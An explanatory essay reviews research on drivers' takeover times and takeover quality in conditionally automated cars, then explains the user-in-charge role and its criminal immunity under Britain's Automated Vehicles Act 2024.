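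A driver approaching roadworks can have her hands on the wheel before she knows what is wrong. She still has to find the roadworks, read the speed limit, check for a vehicle in the next lane and judge whether a gap there will still be open when she reaches it. Researchers call this situation awareness, and they usually divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. She can then decide whether to brake or change lanes. The takeover time ends with her first deliberate steering or braking input.

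A driver who has just taken back control is not yet driving normally. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating under stress, took longer.

### Where researchers start and stop the clock

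*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define takeover time inconsistently. They usually measure it from the request to "the start of manual driving". Some teams place that start at the point when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others use the driver's first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The review used the conscious input and excluded studies that used another definition.

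Even researchers who measure a driver's input set different thresholds for a takeover. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) mentions one experiment that counted braking from 2% of the maximum pressure. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal counted as the takeover because it switched the automation off.

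The choice of end point when timing a takeover can change a study's conclusion. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers take about as long to put their hands on the wheel in easy situations as in difficult ones, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Researchers who stop timing at that point will conclude that the situation hardly matters, but they may find a large effect in the same drivers if they keep timing until a conscious input.

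Researchers also start timing takeovers at different moments. If the car gives no takeover request, they may start when the hazard becomes visible or when the car first behaves oddly. Drivers in ordinary Level 2 cars often take over without any such event. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the system switching off, rather than takeover time.

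*Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, measured takeover time in two ways. In it, 97 people took part in simulator trials at University College London and Loughborough University. In London, the takeover ended when the participant moved the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control. Average times were longer at Loughborough in every condition, although the overall difference was not statistically significant.

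### What makes takeovers faster or slower

The largest attempt to combine these experiments is the meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and includes 520 mean takeover times, measured under different conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each mean describes a group, so some individuals were faster or slower than this range suggests. The longest mean came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had no reason to hurry.

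Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. The within-experiment comparisons provide the best evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
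| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual activity with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

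Drivers with a larger time budget took longer to take over, but they may have been able to act sooner. They could use the extra seconds to check the mirrors, adjust their posture or finish what they were doing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so quickly, and conclude that a low average takeover time is not necessarily a good design target. For the same reason, a slow takeover in an unhurried test is weak evidence that a driver lacks competence.

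Their statistical model shows how the conditions combine. In an urgent situation with an audible alert, a hands-free visual activity and no other road users to consider, it predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, the prediction rises to 3.43 seconds. If it is urgent but the driver is holding a device, the prediction is 2.71 seconds. The model works with logarithms, so the effects multiply:

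2.15 × (3.43 ÷ 2.15) × (2.71 ÷ 2.15) ≈ 4.3 seconds

This is the prediction for a driver who is holding a device and has no reason to hurry.

Alerts made the most difference when they reached people who were looking elsewhere, which a dashboard light may fail to do. Refining the alerts further had little effect. For instance, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time, although they might still help a driver choose the right response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers and researchers put more effort into preparing and training drivers than into inventing new alerts.

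### What people do while the car drives

Most experimenters choose an activity for their participants, but the RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019) describes a study that let people choose their own. Forty-nine experienced drivers brought their own belongings on a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days. Kinnear and colleagues report that 80% of them used a smartphone at some point and 25% read something on paper. Some moved their seats to relax or to make room for a laptop. Others exchanged their driving glasses for reading glasses, which adds a step to the takeover. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday.

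The TRL team reviewed 40 research papers to establish which activities were safe but found no clear answer, partly because the experimenters had used such different tests. The strongest evidence was against handheld devices. Activities that hold a person's gaze, such as watching a film, also seemed worse than those that allow occasional glances at the road. Kinnear and colleagues suggested that drivers could use the car's built-in screen instead of their own devices. The car can switch that screen off when it issues the request, and the driver has nothing to put down.

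Small actions can delay a takeover. In the Department for Transport's study, some participants doing a puzzle in London stopped to put the cap back on their pen. Participants took over in 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average when they had no other activity. When they were playing a game on a handheld phone, they averaged 4.6 seconds in London and 5.3 seconds at Loughborough. Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, for someone drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, for someone reading a magazine.

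In London, 88% of participants playing the phone game took control without fully stopping it and putting the phone away, compared with only 17% at Loughborough. Having to say "Ready to drive" may have prompted the Loughborough participants to put the phone down first, but their group was small and the simulators also differed. The Department for Transport summary links phone use with quicker takeovers, yet in the detailed results the handheld phone had the longest average takeover time at both sites. Whichever is right, people drove with a game still running, which is more worrying than a delay of a second or so.

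### Speed and quality

A driver can have a short takeover time and still take over unsafely, for example by grabbing the wheel after one second and swerving into the next lane. In a much-cited 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, people responded after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had a time budget of 5 seconds, and after 2.89 seconds when they had 7. They also drove worse with the shorter budget. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but steered or braked dangerously hard.

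Crashes would be the most direct measure of takeover quality, but researchers seldom report them. All 36 simulator papers in the review by Soares and colleagues give takeover times, but only eight give crash figures, and four of those report no crashes. In the other four, the crash rate varied between 0 and 60%, depending on the time available, the activity and where people looked. Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues grouped drivers by how they watched the road and found that 45% of the high-risk group crashed, compared with 15% of the low-risk group. Speed and quality can also decline together, as in three of the experiments, where people doing harder activities took longer to take over and crashed more often.

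Drivers can keep their lane poorly even after a takeover counts as complete. On the first day of the five-day commuting study, they strayed up to two metres from the centre of the lane and were often outside the lane markings. They strayed furthest three seconds after taking control. By the fifth day they stayed in the lane, although they still wandered by 0.5 to 0.8 metres. They performed best on the fourth day, when fog forced an unplanned takeover. The researchers inferred that people drive below their ability when they see no need to do better. Practice or urgency could explain part of the improvement, so a poor routine takeover may not predict a poor emergency one.

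In the Department for Transport's trials, eye-tracking showed that people rarely checked their mirrors after a takeover request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. The trials only required them to slow down for roadworks or speed up after congestion. Not checking the mirrors would be more dangerous for a driver who had to move out of a closed lane.

Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), investigated whether the same qualities help drivers take over both quickly and well. Fifty-seven people took over from a simulated car in nine situations, which combined three levels of traffic with three memory tasks. Awareness of the surroundings best predicted how soon they looked at the road and pressed the button to take control. Spare capacity, the margin between what drivers can do and what the situation demands,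 better predicted how hard they braked and how satisfied they were with the result. Liang measured spare capacity partly through drivers' own ratings, and drivers may well report feeling overstretched because a takeover went badly. Still, her results suggest that a test of reaction speed would miss some drivers who are likely to take over badly.

Researchers have no agreed way to score the quality of a takeover. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, note that the variety of measures makes findings hard to combine. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators and show why relying on a single one can mislead. Researchers often use the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. A driver can improve this figure by braking abruptly, but that is uncomfortable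 for passengers, and a following car may not stop in time.

### Fatigue, sleep and age

Long periods of automated driving could slow people's responses, but the results are mixed. Bourrelly and colleagues found longer reaction times and sharper avoidance manoeuvres after a longer automated drive. Anna Feldhütter and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions expected to cause more fatigue and those expected to cause less. They suggested that short rests, or even naps, might have revived some participants before the takeover request.

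Activities other than driving can help people stay awake but also distract them. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which younger drivers became less drowsy when they had something to do, and their takeovers were no worse. For older drivers, the activities did not reduce drowsiness and made takeovers worse. Banning every activity in a Level 3 car could therefore make some drivers safer but others drowsier.

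Evidence about sleep is scarce. In Zhang's meta-analysis, people who had closed their eyes took 1.19 seconds longer than alert people, but resting with closed eyes on an experimenter's instructions is much easier to recover from than deep sleep. Only one of the 36 papers in the simulator review studied a driver who was napping when an urgent request arrived. Sleeping drivers may account for a disproportionate share of the safety risk, because they could take far longer to respond than any awake driver, or not respond at all.

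Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference between older and younger people's takeover times in six experiments, several of which compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but when driving they may compensate by becoming less absorbed in other activities or by taking over as soon as they can. The two experiments on age that Liang and colleagues tabulate fit this explanation. Moritz Körber and colleagues found similar times for both age groups in urgent situations. Li and colleagues found that in an unhurried situation, older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people. These results offer little support for an age limit for Level 3 users, but they provide almost no evidence about drivers over 80, whom experimenters have seldom recruited.

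### Estimating the slowest takeovers

An average of 4.33 seconds is well below the 10-second minimum that UN Regulation 157 sets for automated lane-keeping systems, but safety depends on the slowest drivers. Researchers often publish only a mean and a standard deviation, which was 1.84 seconds for the older readers in Li's experiment. To estimate how many of them would need more than 10 seconds, one has to assume a shape for the distribution.

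A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, is a reasonable choice. It allows no negative times, and it has a longer tail on the slow side, as takeover times usually do. Its two parameters follow from the mean m and the standard deviation s:

σ² = ln(1 + s² ÷ m²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(m) − σ² ÷ 2 = 1.383

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is 2.26 standard deviations above μ. About 1.2% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so about one takeover in 80 would last longer than 10 seconds. The 99.9th percentile is e^(μ + 3.09σ), or about 14 seconds, so only one takeover in a thousand would last longer than that.

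| Assumed distribution | Over 7 s | Over 10 s | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 8.3% | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| Normal | 7.3% | 0.1% | 10.0 s |

The normal and lognormal curves give nearly the same share of drivers above 7 seconds, but their shares above 10 seconds differ more than tenfold. The normal curve is plainly wrong at the low end, since it implies that almost 1% of drivers took over before the request. But Li's figures do not prove that the lognormal curve is right. Cantelli's inequality shows that with this mean and standard deviation, the share above 10 seconds could be anything from zero to about 9.5%, so the precise figure of 1.2% depends on assuming a lognormal curve.

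Some evidence supports the lognormal shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their data better than a normal curve, but their data were mean takeover times from 520 conditions, which may not be distributed like individual drivers' times. In an experiment with no emergency, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and argued that researchers should publish full distributions.

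A smooth curve fitted to takeover times from awake participants cannot account for people who never respond. If one driver in 200 were fast asleep, the share who had not taken over within 10 seconds would rise only from 1.2% to 1.7%, but there would be no 99.9th percentile takeover time, because more than one driver in a thousand would never take over. A longer time budget helps a driver who responds slowly because they are reading, but a sleeping driver would still not respond and would depend on the car's minimal risk manoeuvre.

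The calculation also doesn't show who the slow 1.2% are. If everyone is occasionally slow, each driver will exceed 10 seconds about once in 80 requests. If the same few people are always slow, they will exceed it almost every time, and a test could in principle identify them. Researchers would need to measure each person repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Many experimenters give drivers 7 seconds to take over, a figure that goes back to Gold's 2013 study. Yet Gold's own participants had poor situation awareness with that much time, and Eriksson and Stanton doubted that it would be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Liang and colleagues tabulate studies that recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and attribute the disagreement to differences in drivers, situations, measures of success and the speed of the car. One team found 7 seconds too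 long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

They conclude that no fixed budget can suit everyone and propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and perhaps the driver's history. The buffer gives the driver extra time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the published recommendations. With that buffer, an average older reader from Li's experiment would get 10.3 seconds, while a driver the car expected to respond in 2 seconds would get 8.

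The evidence for the six-second buffer is weak. In eight of the eleven studies in the table, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, researchers who gave people 4 or 7 seconds recommended 7, and those who gave up to 15 recommended 15. The average therefore depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested.

The paper also proposes that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U. As the time budget grows, takeovers first become safer and more comfortable, then slowly get worse. The initial improvement is well supported. The argument for the later decline is that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and that handing over sooner than necessary is inefficient. Liang cites an experiment in which drivers preferred a 7-second interval, while 9 seconds led them to pay more attention to their other activity. But older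 participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The paper presents the curve as a qualitative proposal that still needs testing, and predicts that safety will remain high beyond the peak. If this is right, a budget that is somewhat too long mainly reduces comfort and attention, while one that is too short can cause a crash.

Liang's own experiment could test only the rising part, because everyone had a budget of 7 seconds. Nobody crashed, and the results were best when people had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. But with a fixed budget, having 5 or 6 seconds left means having taken over within 1 or 2 seconds. Those takeovers may have gone well because the driver was more capable or the traffic was lighter, so the result does not show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget. On average, even the people with the most time left said they would have liked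 more.

An adaptive budget also requires an accurate prediction of takeover time. When Liang's model used only lasting characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style, its estimates were wrong by about 1.0 second on average. Adding measures of awareness and spare capacity reduced the error to about 0.9 seconds. Some of these measures, such as how soon the driver checked a mirror, are available only after the request, when it is too late to set the budget. An average error of a second is small compared with a buffer of 6 seconds, but the occasional large errors, which don't show in the average, would matter most.

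A car can give the driver extra time only if it has enough warning of the problem. At 130 km/h, a time budget of 10.3 seconds requires about 370 metres of warning. This is feasible for the end of a motorway or for roadworks marked on a map, and Liang limits her proposal to planned situations of that kind. When a lorry ahead sheds its load, the distance to the load determines the time available, however slowly the driver responds.

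### From experiments to ordinary driving

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments probably shorten the reported times. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and people are about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Researchers also left out anyone who did not respond, which lowers the reported mean. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these influences. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld device, is more likely to carry over to real roads than the exact number of seconds. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

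Participants also know that a request is coming. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), they practised in the simulator for two minutes before a series of takeovers. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a paper on Liang's experiment, states that each person received nine requests, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. The Department for Transport's automated drives lasted two to four minutes. Participants in these studies are in a very different position from a commuter whose car has driven itself through traffic queues for months without a request. The longest study in the TRL review lasted five days.

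Most takeover records from real cars come from safety drivers. Francesca Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers in Californian road tests of automated vehicles. The mean times for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. They cite this as evidence that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. However, the safety drivers' times may be short because they were already watching the road. If so, these times are a poor guide to how fast someone can put down a telephone and drive.

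## The user-in-charge in British law

In British law, the user-in-charge is the person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself. She does not have to watch the road, but she must take over when the car issues a takeover request, which the legislation calls a transition demand. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, devised the role in a review that ended in 2022, and Parliament adopted it in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act determines when the user-in-charge is criminally liable for how the car drives. A separate 2018 statute makes the insurer directly liable for compensation when such a car causes an accident while driving itself.

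### Why the user does not have to watch

The 2018 statute already treated a vehicle as driving itself if no individual was controlling it or needed to monitor it. The Law Commissions had to define monitoring, and listed three things a person might watch: the surroundings, the vehicle's condition and the way the system drives. SAE leaves part of monitoring the vehicle's condition to the user of a Level 3 car, but the Law Commissions gave all three tasks to the vehicle. If a car is safe only when a person monitors any of the three, it is not self-driving, and the person at the wheel is an ordinary driver.

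Most of those who responded to the consultation agreed. They feared that people would rely too heavily on a car called self-driving that still needed watching, especially if it failed often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep anyone alert. The vigilance experiments support that fear. Another argument was that manufacturers would have less reason to build a car that is safe without supervision if the law gave the same status to one that needs it.

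The Law Commissions accepted that a self-driving car may still depend on a person to answer an alert, on certain conditions. The alert must use touch as well as sight and sound. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, and deaf people are allowed to drive, so relying on an alarm and a dashboard light would exclude some people who already hold licences. The user must also have enough time to work out what is happening around the car. If she does not take over, the car must reduce the danger by itself, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. This is a simple form of minimal risk manoeuvre, the action a vehicle takes when nobody answers an alert.

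A substantial minority of respondents wanted a stricter rule requiring the car to stop clear of moving traffic. The Law Commissions thought this unrealistic. Some British motorways use every lane for traffic and have no hard shoulder, so the rule would demand more of the machine than of a human driver, and it might delay self-driving cars for years.

The Law Commissions refused to require the user-in-charge to respond to anything except a transition demand. They worried that she might mishandle a burst tyre or miss a siren. Their more general worry was that a legislator who lists events for the user to handle may end up listing whatever the system cannot do, whether or not a disengaged person could do it. A manufacturer could then blame her for the system's failures.

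Under their approach, a car that cannot cope with floods or ambulances must detect them and issue a transition demand. But the car need not be ready for a meteor strike, and the user should still react to a fire inside the car, because putting out a fire is not part of driving.

### Germany, France and Australia

Other countries had made or proposed different rules by 2022, when the Law Commissions compared them. Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away while an automated system drives, provided they remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive). The driver must take over when the system asks, or when she realises from "obvious circumstances" that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The statute does not define "obvious", but speakers in the upper house of the German parliament gave important road signs and bad weather as examples.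 A driver who is reading may well notice a snowstorm, but she is unlikely to notice a sign or that the car has ignored one.

France requires the user of a Level 3 car to be ready to take over immediately to obey an officer's order to stop, follow the directions of traffic officers or make way for emergency vehicles. The rule seems to rest on the assumption that the user will hear a siren even when not looking at the road. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended a similar duty, which also covered mechanical failure, but allowed the user to respond "without undue delay". That wording gives time to someone who needs a few seconds to look up, but it is vaguer, and the Law Commissions were uneasy about making criminal liability depend on it.

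British law lets the user-in-charge take over at any time. It only forbids the manufacturer from relying on her to do so, which means the car itself must deal with an ambulance or detect that it cannot. The French rule has some merit, since people in cars usually hear sirens and it would be odd to ignore a capable adult in the driving seat, but she is free to help under British law too.

### What the Act provides

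A vehicle legally becomes self-driving when the transport secretary authorises it. Under section 1, it must be able to travel safely and legally with no individual controlling it and nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. Some authorised features need a user-in-charge. A licensed operator oversees journeys that don't need anyone in the driving seat.

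Section 7 defines a transition demand as a demand from the vehicle that the user-in-charge assume control by the end of a set time, the transition period. The period starts when the vehicle communicates the demand. If a car needs to issue such demands, the transport secretary must impose requirements aimed at five results:

- anybody who could lawfully be the user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
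- the period is long enough for the user to get ready and take control;
- the car goes on driving itself safely and legally until the period ends;
- the car alerts the user again when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over by then.

The minister has to secure these results only as far as he or she considers reasonably practicable.

Under section 46, an individual is the user-in-charge of a vehicle if it has an authorised feature of the right kind, the feature is on, and the individual is inside the vehicle and able to take control but is not controlling it. A driver therefore becomes a user-in-charge when she switches the feature on and stops being one when she takes control.

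Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of lights and signals. This immunity can also protect her after she has taken over, if the offence results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge. She loses this later protection if her own driving since the takeover contributed to the offence by falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

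Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations. The most important is an act that takes place after the full period of a properly issued transition demand has ended, unless the act results from the car's breach of the requirements for handling an unanswered demand. The user is also responsible for where the car is parked once she has chosen to leave it, and for unpaid tolls. She also loses the immunity if the feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because of tampering that she did or knew about.

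The tampering exception is deliberately narrow. French law protects a driver only if she switched the system on in accordance with its terms of use. The Law Commissions thought this would encourage manufacturers to write long lists of exclusions. A user told not to use the system in heavy rain, for example, might have to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions preferred cars whose systems cannot be switched on in unsuitable weather. A user who aims a hairdryer at the temperature sensor to make the system work in freezing conditions would still lose her protection.

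Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for everything outside the immunity. She has to insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts and give her details after a collision. However, a court may not treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not in fact bring it about. If she climbs into the back seat, she stops being the user-in-charge and has no immunity for what the car does next, but she keeps a driver's duties until somebody else takes her place or the feature switches off. The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that using the car with nobody in position to control it is a separate offence.

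Under section 51, a defendant who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that no valid transition demand had run out. If she argues instead that the car mishandled an unanswered demand, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. The section also protects a user who could not reasonably have known that the car's authorisation had changed or ended.

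### Three incidents in one transition period

Suppose the transport secretary has authorised a car similar to the BMW 7 Series with its former Level 3 option, and has approved a transition period of 10 seconds. A woman is reading her emails on the built-in screen when the car approaches roadworks on a motorway and issues a transition demand, which starts the 10-second period.

| Time | What happens | Is she immune? | Deciding provision |
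|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car, still driving itself, hits a barrier | Yes | Section 47(2) |
| 9 seconds | She crashes, having taken over at 8 seconds | Only if the car caused the problem and her own driving was good enough | Section 47(3) |
| 12 seconds | Nobody has taken over, and the car stops in a live lane as its authorisation allows | No | Section 48(1) |
| 12 seconds | Nobody has taken over, and the car stops in a way that breaches its requirements | Yes | Section 48(2) |

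In the collision at 6 seconds, the woman is still the user-in-charge because the feature is on and she has not taken control. The car has issued a demand, but the 10-second period has not ended, so the exception for expired demands does not apply, even though a quicker person might have taken the wheel by then. The car was supposed to keep driving safely for the full 10 seconds, and if it committed a traffic infraction, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The woman could still be guilty of an offence unrelated to the car's driving, such as being over the alcohol limit.

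To use the immunity in court, a user-in-charge would have to prove when the transition demand began, and the best evidence would be the car's own data. Ministers told Parliament in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) that insurers will need time-stamped records showing whether the system was active. A defendant needs the same records, accurate to about a second, but is unlikely to hold them.

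When she takes the wheel at 8 seconds, she becomes the driver. Suppose the car had already drifted into the closed lane and she hits a row of cones a second later. The crash results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge, so the outcome depends on how she drove in that second. If she braked but could not stop in time, the immunity should cover her. If she swerved into the next lane without looking and hit another car, a court would have to decide what to reasonably expect of a careful driver who was reading a moment earlier.

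The Law Commissions first proposed a harsher test, under which a user-in-charge would have a defence only if a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence. A team from Connected Places Catapult, a technology organisation, objected that a user who looks up to see an imminent collision will often do worse than a driver who has been paying attention. Punishing her would neither deter anyone nor make the road safer. The Law Commissions agreed and changed the test to what is reasonable in the circumstances, the wording the Act uses. The *Explanatory Notes* still describe the immunity as covering situations that careful driving "could not have avoided". A court should follow the statute, but a user who reads only the Notes will think she has less protection than she does.

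If the car did nothing wrong before it handed over, this part of the immunity does not help her, and she is in the same position as any other driver. The drafting may also leave a gap. Section 48(1) withdraws the immunity for any act after the transition period ends, with no exception for a user who took over in time. Read literally, it would protect her for being in the closed lane at 9 seconds but not at 11, even if the car had put her there and she was trying to get out. This matters little for careless driving, because the prosecution has to prove bad driving anyway, but it could matter for offences that need no such proof. A court might well read the section more generously, since the Law Commissions meant the defence to cover the time immediately after a handover.

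At 10 seconds the car alerts the user-in-charge again, and her immunity ends whether or not she has touched the controls. At 12 seconds the car stops in a live lane and a van runs into it. Failing to answer the demand is not an offence in itself. If the car had parked safely and legally at the side of the road, she would have committed no offence. But stopping unnecessarily in a motorway lane is an offence, and the Law Commissions thought it might also amount to careless or even dangerous driving.

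The user-in-charge's immunity depends on whether the car stopped in the way its authorisation requires. If the authorisation allows the car to stop in its lane and it did so, she has no immunity, however dangerous the stop was. If the car braked violently or left its hazard lights off, contrary to its requirements, she remains immune. A regulator who allows a crude stopping manoeuvre therefore leaves more of the legal risk with the user.

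She would still have an argument under section 49, because the car stopped itself. A prosecutor would presumably reply that her offence was failing to drive when she should have been driving. The *Explanatory Notes* support that reply, since they make her responsible for the outcome of not taking back control. The courts have not yet settled how the two provisions interact.

The result would be different if a stroke had stopped her from answering. A driver usually has a defence if an unforeseeable medical emergency made her unable to drive, but the law reaches this result awkwardly. In England and Wales, a diabetic who loses control after taking insulin can plead automatism (that the conduct was involuntary), while one who loses control after failing to take it has to plead insanity, because the cause is internal. In Scotland, some internal causes may give no defence at all. The Law Commissions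 recommended a specific defence for users-in-charge in Scotland, but the Act's chapter on the user-in-charge does not contain one.

### What the user must be and what she may do

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the requirements for a user-in-charge. She must hold the right driving licence, not be disqualified, and be within the legal limits for alcohol and drugs. She must also be awake, stay in the driving seat and be able to take over the driving within the transition period.

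Most of these requirements come from existing road traffic law. The Law Commissions had recommended new offences for unfit or unqualified users, mirroring those for drivers. The Act achieves much the same result more simply, by treating the user as a driver and withholding immunity for offences relating to the user's condition or qualifications. The only lasting competence requirement is therefore an ordinary driving licence. Users do not have to show that they can take over from an automated system or that they know what its alerts mean.

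The Law Commissions recommended that learner drivers be allowed to act as users-in-charge if they had an approved instructor beside them and the car had dual controls. The insurer Aviva pointed out that learners would otherwise start experimenting with an automated car on their own the day after passing their test.

The Department for Transport says the user may take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen for other things. The screen switches off when the car issues a transition demand. She may not use a mobile phone. This rule is consistent with the takeover experiments, in which handheld devices caused some of the longest delays. The Law Commissions recommended the rule as a cautious start that ministers could relax as evidence accumulated.

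The Law Commissions wanted to make three activities criminal: using a handheld device, viewing a screen that does not cut out, and sleeping. Reading a paper magazine is not among them, although the slowest person in the department's simulator trials was reading one. The Law Commissions suggested that the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, should list acceptable and unacceptable activities so that manufacturers would not each publish their own list. They also cited a poll in which a third of motorists said they had not read the Code since passing their test.

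The user-in-charge is excused from watching the road, but the ban on sleeping gives her a small monitoring duty. The Law Commissions point out that she has to keep track of how drowsy she is, even if there is a camera in the cabin. She has to do this during the sort of uneventful journey that makes people sleepy.

### UN Regulation 157 and the missing number

The 10 seconds in the example come from UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021. It covers systems that steer and control speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. According to the Department for Transport, the car must give the person at least 10 seconds to respond, with clear visual and audible warnings. If she has not responded by then, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. The figure has become an informal benchmark in countries that follow UN vehicle rules, including Japan and the members of the European Union.

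The Act sets no minimum length for the transition period, which only has to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. Ministers can add a figure in regulations. The Law Commissions had declined to choose one because the evidence did not support a single figure and the time people need varies with the situation. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the period on the activities the law allows, so that a car in which people may watch films would need a longer period than one in which they may only eat. Other respondents wanted shorter periods in urgent situations, for example to protect a pedestrian.

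The Law Commissions therefore left the question to be decided when each vehicle was authorised. The company would have to argue in its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its period was long enough, and the authority would evaluate the argument. The Commissions treated 10 seconds as the minimum for lane-keeping systems on motorways and expected official guidance on other systems later.

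The lack of a fixed minimum period allows for a system that needs 20 seconds, which a company might not offer if the law required only 10. But one would be easier to check and easier for users to learn. Without a fixed minimum, a person who hires an unfamiliar car may not know how long her immunity lasts after a demand to take control. The Act requires an alert when the period ends, but no countdown before it.

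### A duty to recover awareness on demand

A critic could object that the Act replaces a duty to watch the road with a duty to regain awareness of it on demand, which people may be no better at. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex, treats the handover as one of the most worrying parts of automated driving, because a disengaged person is less aware and less able to take control. Some respondents to the Law Commissions doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without far more than 10 seconds to do so. They expected users to become tired while disengaged and to lose their driving skills as they drove less.

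The objection describes the law accurately. When the transition period ends, the woman is legally responsible as a driver, whether or not she has understood what is around her. Section 7 does not require the car to wait until she is ready. The alert must be perceptible to anyone who could lawfully be the user-in-charge, but the period only has to be long enough for "the user-in-charge", which a regulator could read as a typical user. On the estimate in the previous section, about one in 80 takeovers by older people who had been reading would take longer than 10 seconds, and those people would lose their immunity while still trying to comply.

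Even so, the new duty is much easier to perform than the old one, because an alarm signals when to act. In the simulator experiments, people who were awake usually took over within seconds, though not always well, whereas the research on vigilance suggests that people probably can't watch reliably for long. The Act also makes some allowance for a clumsy takeover, and the car must be safe without the user-in-charge's help in every situation for which it gives no warning.

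How serious the objection is depends mostly on what the car does if the user fails to take over. If the car can leave the traffic and park, a slow response only delays the journey, but if it can only stop in a live lane, safety depends on how many users respond in time. The Law Commissions saw this and wanted companies to disclose data on how often users were likely to fail. The duty to recover awareness seems reasonable if regulators insist on good data and a safe enough stop. If they accept a crude stop because most people will take over, they will be relying on an ability that no licensing test measures. Whether it is fair to punish the people who fail is a separate question.

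### The call for evidence and what followed

Much of this depends on regulations under the Act. The Department for Transport ran a call for evidence from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. It made no firm proposals, but some of its questions were about requirements well beyond an ordinary driving licence. It asked whether users-in-charge should have specific training, what knowledge and skills the training should give them, and how often they should repeat it or take a test. Regular retesting would be a large change for private motorists, who do not normally take another driving test once they have passed.

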